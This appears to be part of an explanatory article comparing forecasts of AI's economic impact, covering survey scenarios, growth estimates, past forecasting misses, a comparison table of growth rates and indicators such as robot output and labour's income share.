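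The survey also described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical work, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

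Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* describes an apparent paradox in which economists expect large advances in AI but little change in growth. Their forecasts are consistent, however. By 2050 they expected growth of 2% in the slow scenario, 2.8% in the moderate one and 3.5% in the rapid one, which averages about 2.6% when weighted by their own probabilities. The puzzle is why they expect only 3.5% when machines surpass people at most work. They cited slow adoption, ageing populations, infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier technologies. AI experts expected 5.3% in the same scenario.

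The survey partly contradicts Binder's view that economists who forecast slow growth are ruling out full automation, since these economists had just imagined something close to it. But the scenario covers only "most" tasks, and in the bottleneck formula automating most tasks can have a far smaller effect than automating all of them. Respondents also had to imagine all this technology arriving by 2030, so they may not have thought hard about the 20 years after that.

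In a survey by Karger and colleagues, respondents disagreed about growth mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they expected different rates of AI progress. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the gap in published estimates mostly to whether people expect AGI. Both could be right, because the highest published estimates assume machines that can do everything, and no scenario in the survey goes that far.

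### Where forecasts have missed

Forecasts of what AI can do have often been too low. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the length of software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved from 2062 to 2032 in about six years.

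Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project now thinks events are moving at 70% to 90% of the speed predicted in its scenario, *AI 2027*. It judged the section on coding in early 2026 accurate, but China had not merged its AI projects as predicted, and AI research had sped up less than expected. The project graded its own predictions, which may have raised the score, although it published the misses. FutureSearch tracked several forecasters who moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026.

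People have tended to predict that AI would pass tests later than it did and change professions sooner than it has. Hinton made the second mistake about radiologists. The first mistake is a reason to doubt that AGI is decades away, and the second is a reason to doubt that an economic explosion would follow within a few years of AGI.

### Growth scenarios compared

The table compares published growth figures and shows how large an economy of size 1 would be after ten years at each rate. The first two rows use an assumed growth rate of 2% a year without AI.

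| Scenario | Growth | Size after 10 years | Premise that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI adds 0.07 points a year to productivity | 1.2 | Firms automate only about 5% of GDP within ten years |
| OECD researchers, countries most exposed to AI | AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | 1.3 to 1.4 | AI helps with many more tasks, but some sectors lag |
| Economists in the survey, rapid progress | 3.5% a year | 1.4 | AI surpasses people at most work, but society adapts slowly |
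| AI experts in the survey, rapid progress | 5.3% a year | 1.7 | The same AI, with weaker delays |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI | 18% a year | 5 | Machines can do every task, and people keep investing |
| Explosive growth | 30% a year | 14 | Machines do every task, and technology or industry also feeds on itself |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | About 50% a year, physical output only | 58 | Robots build more robots and factories |

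The largest gap is between 5.3% and 18%, where the assumption changes from machines doing most work to machines doing all of it. Better AI that still needs people for essential tasks moves an economy within the upper half of the table. Physical automation matters most for the last two rows.

None of these figures is a probability, but Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Very capable AI could also end growth, and human extinction is one of the five futures that O'Neill and colleagues compare.

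### What to measure

Since experts disagree mostly about effects, better test scores will not settle much. Measures of use, investment and output would be more informative.

- **Productivity growth.** US output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, then slowed again, so a few years at 2.7% would fit both views. Several years above 4% would be hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's estimate.
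- **Share of work done with AI.** The panel's median forecast is that AI will assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. The 2024 estimate was between 0.5% and 3.5%.
- **Robot output.** Robotic arms are a better guide than humanoids, whose production is growing quickly from almost nothing. In an industrial explosion, the doubling time for arms should fall from eight years to a year or two. For humanoids, output above 500,000 a year would mean that gear makers had expanded.
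- **Investment's share of output.** It is about a fifth in the United States. Robots that could staff new factories would make investment far more profitable, and the share should rise towards half. A rise caused only by data centres would say little about factories, and China has invested more than 40% of its output for years while its growth slowed.
- **Time from discovery to use.** The most optimistic quarter of the panel expects AI-discovered drugs to make up half of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expects a tenth. Because a drug takes about ten years to reach the market, many of those drugs would have to be in trials by the early 2030s, unless AI also shortens the trials.
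- **Labour's share of income.** If machines were replacing labour in general, this should fall well below its long-standing level of about 60%, even if total growth were hard to measure.

Robot production and investment should rise before productivity does, because people have to build the machines before the machines can produce anything. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after full automation begins, and output could look ordinary for most of that time. Flat figures in 2030 would be strong evidence against forecasts of a transformed economy by then, but only weak evidence against a forecast of AGI in 2040.
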